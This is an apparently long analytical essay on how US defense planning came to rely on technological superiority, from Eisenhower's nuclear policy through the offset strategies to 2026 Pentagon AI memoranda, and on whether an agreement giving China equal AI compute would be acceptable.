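# American Military-Technological Superiority and the Prospect of AI Compute Parity with China

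## How the United States came to rely on better weapons rather than more of them

Since the 1950s the United States has planned to use better technology against larger armies instead of trying to match their size. The advantage came first from nuclear weapons, then from precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. Since 2014 the Pentagon has looked to artificial intelligence for the next one. AI runs on computing power, so an agreement that gave China and the United States equal amounts of it would test whether a defense establishment that built its plans on technological advantage could accept equality in the resource behind future military AI.

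That resource is called compute, meaning the specialized chips that developers use to train and operate AI systems, and the data centers and power that run them. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over very large quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as writing software or sorting satellite photographs. Compute parity means equal AI computing power for the two countries, which could be measured by national totals, counting every civilian and military data center; by military holdings, counting only what the armed forces control; or by the largest single cluster, the biggest group of chips that can work together on one training run. The countries can easily be equal on one measure and unequal on another. If one spreads its chips over fifty sites and the other puts them in three, they can have the same national total but very different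 largest clusters. If their largest clusters are equal, one country might still be able to run ten times as many copies of a model as the other.

The American tradition is one of qualitative superiority, an advantage in the performance of weapons, sensors, software and training, as opposed to their number. (The "qualitative military edge" of US law is a commitment to keep Israel ahead of its regional adversaries, and a different thing.)

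### The arithmetic of an offset

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an opponent's larger forces by competing where one's own side is stronger, usually in technology. In the model that British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number of enemy weapons firing at it. If one side has A weapons of effectiveness a, and the other has B weapons of effectiveness b, the two are evenly matched when aA² = bB². Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality, which makes a numerical disadvantage hard to offset. A force outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective, and a force outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective. Real battles follow the equations only loosely, but Cold War planners used the fourfold figure as a conventional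 estimate, which implied that a somewhat better tank would not be enough.

Dwight Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons rather than trying to match the Soviet army's size. The journalist Peter Grier, writing in *Air Force Magazine* in 2016, cites a CIA estimate from the time that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions available on the central front in Europe and could have another 125 ready within a month, while the United States had 29 active divisions in all. Eisenhower thought that matching the Soviet forces would ruin the budget, so in 1953 he adopted a policy of threatening an atomic strike at a time and place of Washington's choosing. The United States had held 841 warheads at the end of 1952, against an estimated 120 for the Soviet Union. Defense spending fell from almost 14 percent of GDP in 1953 to 9.7 percent in 1956, and the Army lost some 40 percent of its strength. Critics,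 most prominently the Army's General Maxwell Taylor, doubted that a president would risk the destruction of Chicago to defend Berlin. As the 1960s approached, European allies and Eisenhower's own secretary of state had come to share that doubt, even though American warheads still outnumbered Soviet ones ten to one.

### Nuclear parity and the second offset

By the mid-1970s the United States had lost its ten-to-one advantage. The Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity, which Washington was also writing into arms agreements. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), a history for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, explains how this weakened NATO's plan to stop an offensive by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact with short-range nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft. A threat to use nuclear weapons first is believable from a side that would come out ahead if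 the war escalated. Now that the arsenals were roughly equal, escalation would ruin both sides, so the threat was much less believable. The aircraft looked doubtful too, because Soviet-designed air defenses had proved very effective against American-built jets over Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. NATO therefore had to rely more on conventional ground forces, where the Warsaw Pact was strongest.

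Estimates of the Soviet bloc's numerical advantage varied. William Perry, who ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981 and later became secretary of defense, recalled in a 1997 speech, *Perry on Precision Strike*, that the other side had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armored personnel carriers. Pentagon figures from the period were lower, putting the Warsaw Pact's tank force at a little over twice the size of NATO's. Production could not have closed either gap. To match the Soviet Union weapon for weapon, the United States would have had to roughly triple its output of weapons and then double its peacetime Army to man them, soon after Vietnam. Soviet equipment was also improving. Commanders Digest (1977), a Pentagon periodical, warned that the country increasingly faced "quantity and quality" together.

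Perry said the offset strategy "was simply a necessity" and had not taken any brilliance. His superior, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, argued that with nuclear forces approximately equal, the United States needed its technological advantages to offset the Soviet Union's numerical, systemic and geographical strengths. He added that having the technology did not ensure that anyone would turn it wisely into weapons. Both men built on earlier work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* traces the strategy's development through four presidencies, from Nixon to Reagan. Throughout, there were skeptics who, as Perry recalled, expected the new equipment to fail in the confusion of battle and thought it too complex for soldiers to operate and maintain.

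In testimony quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Perry said he wanted American forces to be able to hit directly any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. Accuracy can substitute for numbers because of another square law, under which halving the miss distance is worth roughly as much as dropping four times as many bombs. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs fall. In 1944 it was about 3,500 feet for the American Eighth Air Force, according to the U.S. Department of War speech *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*. If a bomb must land within 50 feet to destroy its target, and misses scatter evenly in all directions, each bomb dropped with that accuracy has about one chance in 7,000 of destroying it. With a circular error probable of 50 feet, the chance is one in two.

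In 1975 a study program funded by DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency recommended conventional weapons with "near zero miss." The studies had worked through Soviet invasion plans on real maps. Van Atta and colleagues report that this work led to the idea that sufficiently accurate conventional weapons could break up an attack that planners had expected to need nuclear weapons to stop.

### Assault Breaker, stealth and the chips underneath

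Assault Breaker, a program DARPA began in 1978, tried to build a complete system for finding and destroying tanks. Its targets were the later waves of Warsaw Pact armor, still moving up behind the front. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the purpose was to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet attack before those waves arrived. An airborne radar called Pave Mover found vehicles deep in enemy territory. Data links sent its readings to a processing station on the ground, where an "attack coordination center" combined the reports and directed the strike. The radar then guided a missile to the target area, where the missile released submunitions, small weapons that used their own seekers to find tanks and steer into them.

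In December 1982, at the White Sands range in New Mexico, one missile released five submunitions over five tanks parked in a field and scored five direct hits. The effort had cost a little more than $200 million, and the Pentagon's anniversary speaker admitted to "some flubbing" in the final tests. The Soviet general staff still took it seriously. Its chief, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, said in 1984 that such "reconnaissance strike complexes" could have the same effect on tank formations as low-yield nuclear weapons. Yet the United States never fielded the complete system. The Air Force preferred to drop weapons from manned aircraft and the Army preferred ground launchers and helicopters, so the radar and the missile went into service separately, as JSTARS and ATACMS. Van Atta and colleagues found that self-guiding submunitions were only beginning to reach the forces in 2003.

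Stealth development went faster, partly because it needed only one service and one contractor. A stealth aircraft is shaped and built to give enemy sensors almost nothing to detect. The Air Force saw limited value in a plane that gave up speed and maneuverability and flew only at night. After Lockheed flew two small demonstrators under the name Have Blue, Perry ordered a secret combat version, the F-117A. He set a four-year target for the first operating aircraft and chaired the review panel himself. The strategy centered on what Perry called the "reconnaissance strike force," which combined reconnaissance to find targets, precision weapons to strike them, and stealth aircraft to deliver the weapons.

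All three depended on microelectronics. A processor had to separate a column of tanks from the surrounding landscape in the radar returns, and a seeker could fit inside a submunition only if its electronics were very small. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* lists microelectronics and data processors among the technologies the agency brought together, and Van Atta and colleagues call microelectronics and the information technologies built on it "a central driver" of the change in warfare. The Pentagon's appointments reflected the shift. Malcolm Currie, who took charge of defense research in 1974, was the first person in that post with a background mainly in electronics. His predecessors had all come from nuclear weapons. He put another electronics specialist, George Heilmeier, in charge of DARPA, and Perry, who succeeded Currie, had built surveillance systems.

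The Pentagon put the American lead in microelectronics and computers at five to ten years, and *Commanders Digest* counted the country's large and competitive civilian high-technology industry as a strong advantage. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) recounts that the Soviet Union bought and stole computer technology instead of creating its own, while a US-led coalition embargoed sales and the Reagan administration openly displayed the lethality of its "computer-infused weapons." Computing was thus already a strategic resource, though in a different form from today's. The chips that mattered were inside radars and missiles, where an advantage depended on their quality and how well engineers combined them, and nobody proposed comparing countries by their total computing power.

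### The Gulf War as proof

"Thankfully, we never had our offset strategy tested," Perry said of the war in Europe that did not come. The closest test was in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had mostly Soviet equipment, including the kind of air defenses that had troubled American pilots in Vietnam, but the F-117A got through them. *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, puts the coalition's dead at 240 out of 795,000 troops. That is fewer than one in 3,000, and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of losses had been too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

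The historian Carter Malkasian writes that most observers took the main lesson of the Gulf War to be that technology was now decisive. War on the Rocks quotes Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the systems of the offset years had made victory "inevitable." Perry went further. He said that against an enemy of about equal numbers, the technology had done more than offset a disadvantage, because it had let the United States win quickly and with remarkably few casualties. The Pentagon accordingly began to speak of "force dominance" instead of an offset. An offset makes up for smaller numbers, so a country that was no longer outnumbered could in principle do without one, whereas dominance requires superiority even when numbers are equal. Government auditors objected that cheap unguided bombs had contributed more in Iraq, since American aircraft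 had dropped far more of them. Perry answered that the right measure was targets destroyed.

Biddle thought that nearly everyone had misread the war. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and at least 600 of those fought back, so bombing had not removed the opposition on the ground. Better American tanks could not explain the result either. Marines in 1960s tanks, without the night-vision sights or heavy guns of the Army's newer M1A1, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost to a skilled mock enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s. Biddle also rejected the explanation, which he associates with the political scientist John Mueller, that the Iraqis had lost the will to fight, because elite Republican Guard troops had counterattacked under heavy fire.

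He proposed that Iraqi units made elementary mistakes and that advanced weapons made those mistakes far deadlier than older weapons would have. The Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave no protection and made the tanks' positions visible from thousands of meters away. The Guard's outposts failed to report the American approach, so many crews were in air-raid shelters when the ground attack began. At the battle of 73 Easting, named for a line on the map, a troop of 9 American tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes.

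The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army had reconstructed this battle minute by minute in a computer simulation. Biddle used the simulation to rerun the battle with 68 American vehicles, correcting the Iraqi errors or removing American advantages one at a time.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy (as in 1991) | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
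| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a strung-out American formation | Poor positions, no warning | more than 25 |

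With both technological advantages, the simulated Americans lost more vehicles to a competent defense than they lost with neither advantage to an incompetent one. This result comes from one model of one battle, and Biddle concedes that simulation is not reality. The competent defense is also a demanding standard, because it assumes that the Iraqi crews are as good as the American ones throughout. The second and third rows therefore matter as much as the fourth. When the defense left even one serious error uncorrected, the Americans could use their technology to win with almost no losses. If Biddle is right, the technological edge is less valuable against the best opponents but more valuable than ever against everyone else.

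Four analysts answered Biddle in *International Security*, and his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) summarizes their arguments and replies to them. As Biddle read him, Thomas Keaney mainly credited air technology. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasized "situation awareness," meaning the coalition's better picture of the battlefield. Daryl Press challenged Biddle most directly, arguing that superior technology and superior skill were each sufficient, so the war would have gone the same way with only one of them. He cited the battle of Burqan, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi Al Batin, where M1A1s won at close range and he thought Iraqi skill could have made no difference.

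Biddle's reply on the first battle is persuasive, since the Marines there were mostly defending, and defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses. On the second, he pointed out that the Iraqis did destroy four M1A1s, and that at least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored between four and eleven hits. A battle against such inaccurate crews is a poor test of what a skilled defender could do. But the two men disagreed partly because Press was explaining why the coalition won so decisively, while Biddle was explaining why it lost so few people. Press may well be right about the victory, and Biddle himself says that a coalition win surprised nobody. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" and gave weight to the superior training and equipment of American and British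 ground troops, which is not far from Biddle's view. Even the Pentagon's anniversary speaker was sure that the United States would have beaten Iraq regardless. He listed a professional force and realistic training exercises alongside the weapons.

If Biddle is right, the value of a technological lead over China depends heavily on how well Chinese forces fight, and they have not fought a major war since 1979. He also argued that the Pentagon should not fund faster modernization by cutting training. Perry's view of the Gulf War had more influence, and in 1997 he promised that force dominance would remain the "touchstone" of Pentagon planning for years to come. His view also influenced Beijing. Chinese military writings on the war do mention the need for better personnel, as The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) notes, but their major lesson was joint operations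 built on the American idea of a technological revolution in warfare. By the war's 25th anniversary, the Pentagon's speaker was telling veterans that adversaries were rapidly acquiring their own guided weapons and battle networks.

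## From the third offset to AI at the center of defense planning

By 2014 the spread of guided weapons had become a central problem for American planners. While US forces spent more than a decade fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia built accurate long-range missiles, networks to direct them, and air defenses that made it much harder for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe. Planners called this threat anti-access and area denial. With enough accurate missiles, an opponent can make the waters and airbases near its coast too dangerous for American forces to use, without having to defeat the American fleet at sea. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's joint history office, describes both countries as at or near parity in the technologies of the second offset. American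 commanders, especially in the Pacific, were warning that they lacked the basic tools for a war with China.

Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense that May, weeks after Russia annexed Crimea. He was a retired Marine artillery officer who had worked for years at Washington think tanks, and in January he had co-written the report *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. He had also watched a video in which Paul Kaminski, who had worked on stealth under Perry, presented nuclear weapons and precision weapons as two uses of a single "offset strategy." Work decided that the country needed a third. Gentile and colleagues point out that this history was partly meant to sell the idea, since nobody in Eisenhower's day had spoken of a first offset and the second was never tested by a Soviet invasion.

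Earlier offsets had made up for smaller numbers, but the third had to make up for the loss of a lead in quality, in a war fought close to the opponent's home. In the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, the transcript of a 2015 public conversation, Work said his planners had asked how to fight great powers that "have as many guided weapons as you do" and also have the home-field advantage. The Pentagon responded to equality in one technology by looking for superiority in another, as it had after nuclear parity in the 1970s.

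Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the effort on November 15, 2014, as the Defense Innovation Initiative. According to Military Times' *Hagel launches plan to maintain high-tech military* (2014), he listed the promising fields as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing, but did not include AI.

### Why the Pentagon settled on autonomy and AI

Work took the idea from a study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. He recalled that every member had told him some version of "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point." The military argument for AI was mainly about speed. When both sides have accurate missiles, much depends on who first finds the other and decides how to respond. Work thought machines could help with both, and that uncrewed vehicles would let American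 forces spread out and operate from farther away. He also believed China and Russia now planned to win by attacking the networks that connect American weapons, so the weapons had to be able to do more on their own.

Work described five building blocks. Learning machines would respond to attacks that came too fast for people, such as a cyberattack or a missile arriving at six times the speed of sound. Other machines would help commanders make better decisions; his example was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Wearable electronics would assist individual soldiers, crewed and uncrewed vehicles would fight together, and some weapons would operate autonomously. With all five on one network, Work said, the United States would have the "reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century." "Reconnaissance strike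 complex" was the Soviet name for what Assault Breaker had tried to build. None of the five building blocks concerned how much computing power the country had.

Work said he did not think the advantage would last 40 years and called it "a temporal advantage." He assumed that others would copy the United States quickly. Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue Enhanced Human Ops DepSecDef Wonders* (2015) quotes him as content with fast followers "as long as we're a fast leader." This was a more modest aim than the near-monopoly in guided weapons that American forces had enjoyed after the Cold War, but it still required a lead that the Pentagon would have to keep renewing.

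### What the third offset bought

The money was modest too. Work had expected about $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for war games, experiments and demonstrations. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon asked for $3.6 billion for that year and $18 billion over five years, including more than $6 billion for secret capabilities. Katherine Blakeley, an analyst quoted in CSBA's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President*, expected a total of $12 billion to $15 billion over five years. By that piece's narrow count, which left out programs that had little to do with the strategy, the Pentagon was investing only about $1 billion out of a budget of more than $600 billion. Even the $3.6 billion request was only roughly 0.6 percent of that budget.

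Much of the visible work consisted of small projects. Funding for the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looked for new uses for existing weapons, grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The office adapted the SM-6 air-defense missile to attack ships and worked on swarms of very small drones. A new office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, gave technology companies contracts in about 60 days. One $1.5 million project gave Navy SEALs two small drones for raids. The first blew open a door, and the second flew in and mapped the room before anyone entered. Raj Shah, who ran the office, told RAND's researchers that the real value was in showing the Pentagon a different way to buy technology.

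The Pentagon needed a different approach because it no longer paid for most of the important research. The government and its contractors had led during the first two offsets, but by 2014 commercial companies were ahead in many of the fields Work cared about, and their worldwide market mattered more to them than defense contracts. The risk of relying on these companies became clear with Project Maven, which Work launched in April 2017 to process drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. Maven became the third offset's best-known success in AI, but employees at Google, which was helping to build it, protested against taking part in "the business of war," and the company became reluctant to continue.

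Gentile and colleagues conclude that the short-lived third offset produced no set of capabilities that offset China's or Russia's, and that it was too early to judge its later effects. They credit it with changing how the Pentagon thought. In 2014 the White House still resisted language that described China as a potential adversary. The 2018 National Defense Strategy called China a strategic competitor, ranked competition between states above terrorism, and listed AI and autonomy among particularly important technologies. By then Work had left, and his successor had lost interest in the panel Work created to drive the effort, chairing it only once.

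The claim of influence rests heavily on interviews with Work and people who had worked with him, and they had reason to see the 2018 strategy as their own achievement. Gentile and colleagues accept that the shift might have happened anyway. Russia's war in Ukraine and China's construction of islands in the South China Sea were pushing Washington in the same direction. But each later plan took Work's choice of technology as its starting point.

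### Hasik's objection

In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018), a professor at the National Defense University, questioned that choice, arguing that autonomy and AI "may not be realms of enduring comparative advantage." The Soviet Union had been a closed society with weak computing, but China belonged to the world economy and could obtain the same commercial technology as American manufacturers. The best work was also increasingly commercial. He thought it quite possible that Alphabet, Uber or Ford would build a reliable self-driving truck well before any defense contractor did.

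He also questioned which side the offset would favor. American forces crossing the Pacific depend on ports, airbases, supply depots and aircraft carriers, which are all large targets. Chinese forces fight near home and can hide their missiles across almost a continent. If AI makes precision weapons deadlier against concentrated forces, and both sides have it, China gains more. Hasik compared this to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was a great technical achievement, but it made every older battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, and so almost gave Germany hope of catching up. He proposed using geography instead, through a distant blockade of Chinese trade that required no technological leap.

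The first half of this argument is strongest for software. Hasik judged the American position by its software industry, and ideas and code spread easily. Chips and data centers spread less easily because a rival has to make or buy each chip and then find the power to run it. An advantage in hardware might last longer than one in algorithms, particularly if Washington restricts exports of the best chips, as it has done since 2022. The second half of the argument, about geography, does not depend on who is ahead in software. If Hasik is right, equal AI would not produce an equal military balance in the western Pacific, and the United States would need some other advantage to reach military parity there.

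### Where compute enters the plans

The Pentagon's first AI strategy dates from 2018, and the department published a summary in February 2019. The Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) linked the summary's release to a White House order on AI signed the day before. The summary described computing as a shared service, alongside the common data and software tools that would let units across the military build their own applications. The Pentagon wanted enough computing for its own use and did not present it as something to deny a rival.

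The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence produced the first of these plans to treat computing hardware as a strategic asset in itself. Congress created the commission in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chairman and Work as vice chairman. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that an adversary who overtook the United States in semiconductors could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips.

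The commission's standard resembled those of the second offset, when the Pentagon measured its lead over Soviet electronics in years. It covered how advanced each country's chips were, but not how many it had. A country two generations behind can still match its rival's total computing power if it installs enough older chips and can supply the electricity, so the recommendation is not a rule about compute parity on any of the three measures. It would affect parity indirectly, by making it more expensive for China to reach.

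After the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its mission. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's former Pentagon aides, led the project. In 2023 it proposed a successor to the third offset called Offset-X, meant to achieve and keep military-technological superiority over every potential adversary. Much like Work's strategy, Offset-X emphasized people and machines working together, dispersed forces connected by networks, and better software.

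President Joe Biden made the connection to quantity more directly in his national security memorandum on AI of October 2024. He wrote that AI development depended heavily on computing resources, so the United States could keep its lead only by continuing to develop the most sophisticated AI chips and to build the most advanced AI data centers. Besides a lead in chips, the country now needed data centers full of them, which an agreement on compute would count.

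### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

The Trump administration put compute into the Pentagon's strategy. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three coordinated memoranda dated January 9, 2026, and a speech Secretary Pete Hegseth gave three days later. In the AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He cites an executive order that makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, and says military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future.

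He tells the department to concentrate its investment on America's "core asymmetric advantages," and lists five: AI computing, model innovation, entrepreneurial dynamism, capital markets, and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations. An advantage is asymmetric only if the other side lacks it, so equality in national computing totals would by definition remove the first. The other four would remain, though they are partly tied to computing. Investors fund data centers because they expect a return from their use, and developers need large amounts of compute to train and test better models. The operational data depends least on computing, but the military still needs inference to use it.

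In a paragraph headed "AI Compute," Hegseth promises "substantial resources" to expand the department's access to computing, from data centers to "the edge," meaning the vehicles, sensors and field units where soldiers use it. He plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing, set technical standards for secure data centers, and use a scientific computing platform the government is developing under its Genesis Mission. He gives no quantity or date for the expansion, although the document sets many deadlines for other work, including 30 days for catalogs of military data, 60 days for hiring plans, and six months for the first demonstrations of new projects.

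The word "access" matters for any agreement because the Pentagon does not intend to own most of the computing it relies on. If it can rent capacity from commercial data centers, a limit on computing the military owns would leave out much of what the armed forces could use in a crisis, so national totals would be the more meaningful figure. The same would apply to China to the extent that its military can use commercial computing.

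Several of the seven projects Hegseth launches would use a great deal of inference. One gives AI models to three million military and civilian personnel at every level of classification. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A third speeds up simulation. For such work, the number of models the military can run at once may matter more than the size of the largest training cluster.

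Hegseth also wants the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and the Pentagon takes a year to install a new model, its soldiers could be using older models than a faster Chinese military. With a 30-day delay, they would keep five months of that lead. The rule's benefit depends on a commercial lead that the Pentagon does not control and that equal compute might shorten.

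Fast fielding leaves less time for testing. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers," and he creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. He writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He does not define alignment. In AI research it means that a system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, but in a Pentagon memorandum it could also mean agreement among offices. Either way, he considers delay the greater risk. An official who holds that view would probably resist a limit on compute, even one that bound China equally, because it could slow the department down.

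The memorandum also addresses the problem that Google's employees had exposed. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include language permitting "any lawful use," so that a supplier's own policies cannot restrict military applications. Other parts of the department have taken up the strategy. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink writes that carrying it out is essential to maintaining dominance in air and space. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by INSS at the National Defense University, goes further and interprets Hegseth's strategy as making AI a central pillar of national power. Neither document proposes a separate requirement for compute, but both assume that the United States will stay ahead.

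### The intelligence agencies

The intelligence community reached some of these conclusions before the Pentagon. In 1999 the CIA set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm, because it had decided that private companies were producing the most innovative technology. Stephanie O'Sullivan helped chair Work's panel on the third offset while she was the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. She told Gentile and colleagues that Work had not needed to persuade the agencies, since they were already doing much of what he wanted.

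Intelligence agencies are interested in AI because they have more material than people can examine. The Pentagon created Maven to help process drone footage that had overwhelmed human analysts, and another early project used machine learning to search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles. The amount of such work an agency can do depends directly on the compute it has for inference. If a model needs a fixed amount of compute for each image, twice the compute lets an agency check twice as many images in a day, or the same images twice as often. Human analysts still have to judge what the model finds, so the agency's understanding will usually grow less than the volume of images it checks.

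Biden's 2024 memorandum turned this into a planning requirement. He told the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy Departments to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they planned, built or renovated computing facilities and, where appropriate, to design facilities that could use frontier models for intelligence analysis. One project in Hegseth's memorandum aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years." Hegseth also orders intelligence data opened to AI on the same 30-day schedule as other military data.

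The agencies also see AI as a contest with China. In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, they judged that Beijing had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Besides needing more compute for their own work, the agencies have reason to care about how much China obtains, because they expect Beijing to use it to pursue that goal.

### A lead without a required size

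Hegseth sets no ratio of American to Chinese compute and no minimum lead, and he does not name China or any other adversary. The word "parity" appears in his memorandum only in the heading "AI Model Parity," where it means keeping the military's models level with the newest commercial ones. The strategy's classified annexes could contain more specific goals. Among the public documents from Hagel onward, the closest thing to a numerical standard was the commission's call for a two-generation lead in chips, which was a temporary body's advice about chip quality.

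Hegseth also does not expressly forbid an agreement on equal compute, but this is weak evidence that he would accept one, since he was writing instructions for his own department and had no such proposal to answer. His stated aim is dominance. Equality plainly would not satisfy that aim, and even a small lead might not. But he takes the aim from an executive order, which a president who wanted an agreement could replace without having to overturn any published calculation of how much compute the military needs.

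## The case that parity in compute is unacceptable

One objection to trading Hegseth's goal of dominance for an agreement on equal compute is that it would leave the United States weaker overall than China in the western Pacific. A war between them would probably take place near China's coast. The United States would have fewer ships and missiles there, and far fewer factories to replace what it lost, so its forces would have to make up the difference in quality. The Pentagon expects AI to supply the next gains in quality, and compute is the ingredient of AI that China finds hardest to get. An agreement that equalized national totals of compute would therefore remove an American advantage in quality without reducing China's advantage in numbers.

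Harold Brown reasoned similarly in the 1970s, when nuclear equality made him want a technological lead elsewhere. The argument applies most directly to total national compute, since an agreement that equalized only the largest clusters would let the United States keep part of its advantage.

### Ships, missiles and shipyards

The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power counted more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy and forecast 435 by 2030. The US Navy had just under 300, with duties on every ocean. If the US Navy kept three-fifths of its ships in the Pacific, a goal it adopted in 2012, China's navy would outnumber it there by about two to one, not counting the ships of Japan and other allies. The ship count somewhat overstates China's advantage, because American warships are larger on average and carry more missiles.

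The difference in shipbuilding is much greater. In an estimate that became public in 2023, the US Office of Naval Intelligence put China's shipyard capacity at about 23 million tons and America's at less than 100,000, a ratio of more than 230 to one. Most of the Chinese capacity is commercial, and a yard that builds container ships cannot quickly switch to destroyers. But in a long war, China would have far more docks and welders to repair damaged ships and build new ones.

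According to the same Pentagon report, China also had about 2,700 ballistic missiles of less than intercontinental range and about 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. Until 2019 a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. American aircraft, ships and submarines carry long-range missiles, but the stocks are small. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week in a war over Taiwan.

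### What inferior numbers cost

Lanchester's square law also gives the number of survivors. If A and B are the numbers of units still fighting, and a and b their effectiveness, then aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger term at the start wins, and the difference between the terms determines how many of its units survive.

Suppose 100 American units, each with an effectiveness of 2, face 200 Chinese units, each with an effectiveness of 1. The American term is 2 × 100², or 20,000, and the Chinese term is 1 × 200², or 40,000. When the last American unit is gone, the difference of 20,000 remains, so about 141 Chinese units survive (the square root of 20,000). The table gives the result for other levels of quality. It is an illustration and does not forecast any real battle.

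| Quality of each American unit, relative to a Chinese unit | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | China | about 173 |
| 2 | China | about 141 |
| 3 | China | 100 |
| 4 | Neither | 0 |
| 5 | United States | about 45 |

The Americans lose their whole force at both equal and double quality, but they destroy only 27 Chinese units at equal quality and 59 at double quality. A government deciding whether to start a war might care about that difference even if it expected to win.

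The law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, that each side always knows which targets it has already destroyed, and that effectiveness never changes. It also assumes that both sides commit everything at once, with no reinforcements, surprises or retreats. A war in the Pacific would break most of these assumptions. Ships exchange missiles in salvos and shoot some of the incoming ones down, so the American naval officer Wayne Hughes built a separate model for them. Numbers are still very valuable in his model, because to draw with a fleet twice its size, a fleet needs ships that are each twice as good at striking, intercepting missiles and surviving hits. AI might plausibly help with the first two, but it would do much less to help a hull survive an explosion.

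None of these figures measures compute, and the conclusion depends heavily on how compute converts into the quality of a ship or a missile, which no one has shown. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74 percent in mid-2025 and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of a little over five to one in national totals. If quality rose in direct proportion to compute, the smaller American force would win with about 49 units left, but would be completely defeated under an agreement on equal totals. If doubling quality took ten times the compute, the Americans would be only 1.65 times as good per unit, and they would need a hundred times China's compute to draw. They would then lose with or without the agreement, though the agreement would raise the number of Chinese survivors from about 153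 to 173.

Both conversion rates are invented. Parity is a disaster under the first, but under the second it is a modest loss in a war that the United States was already losing. Anyone who calls parity unacceptable because of China's numbers is therefore assuming that quality rises fairly steeply with compute.

### Why the argument is about chips

China has most of what it needs to develop AI apart from advanced compute. According to the Atlantic Council, access to cutting-edge compute was America's "one true advantage" until late 2025, because Chinese companies already had top researchers, comparable data and models close to the best American ones. China also generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024. In Senate testimony for the American AI company Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable"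 factor that could let China close the gap. Washington cannot prevent China from training engineers or building power stations, but it can restrict chips, because companies in the United States and allied countries make nearly all of the best ones.

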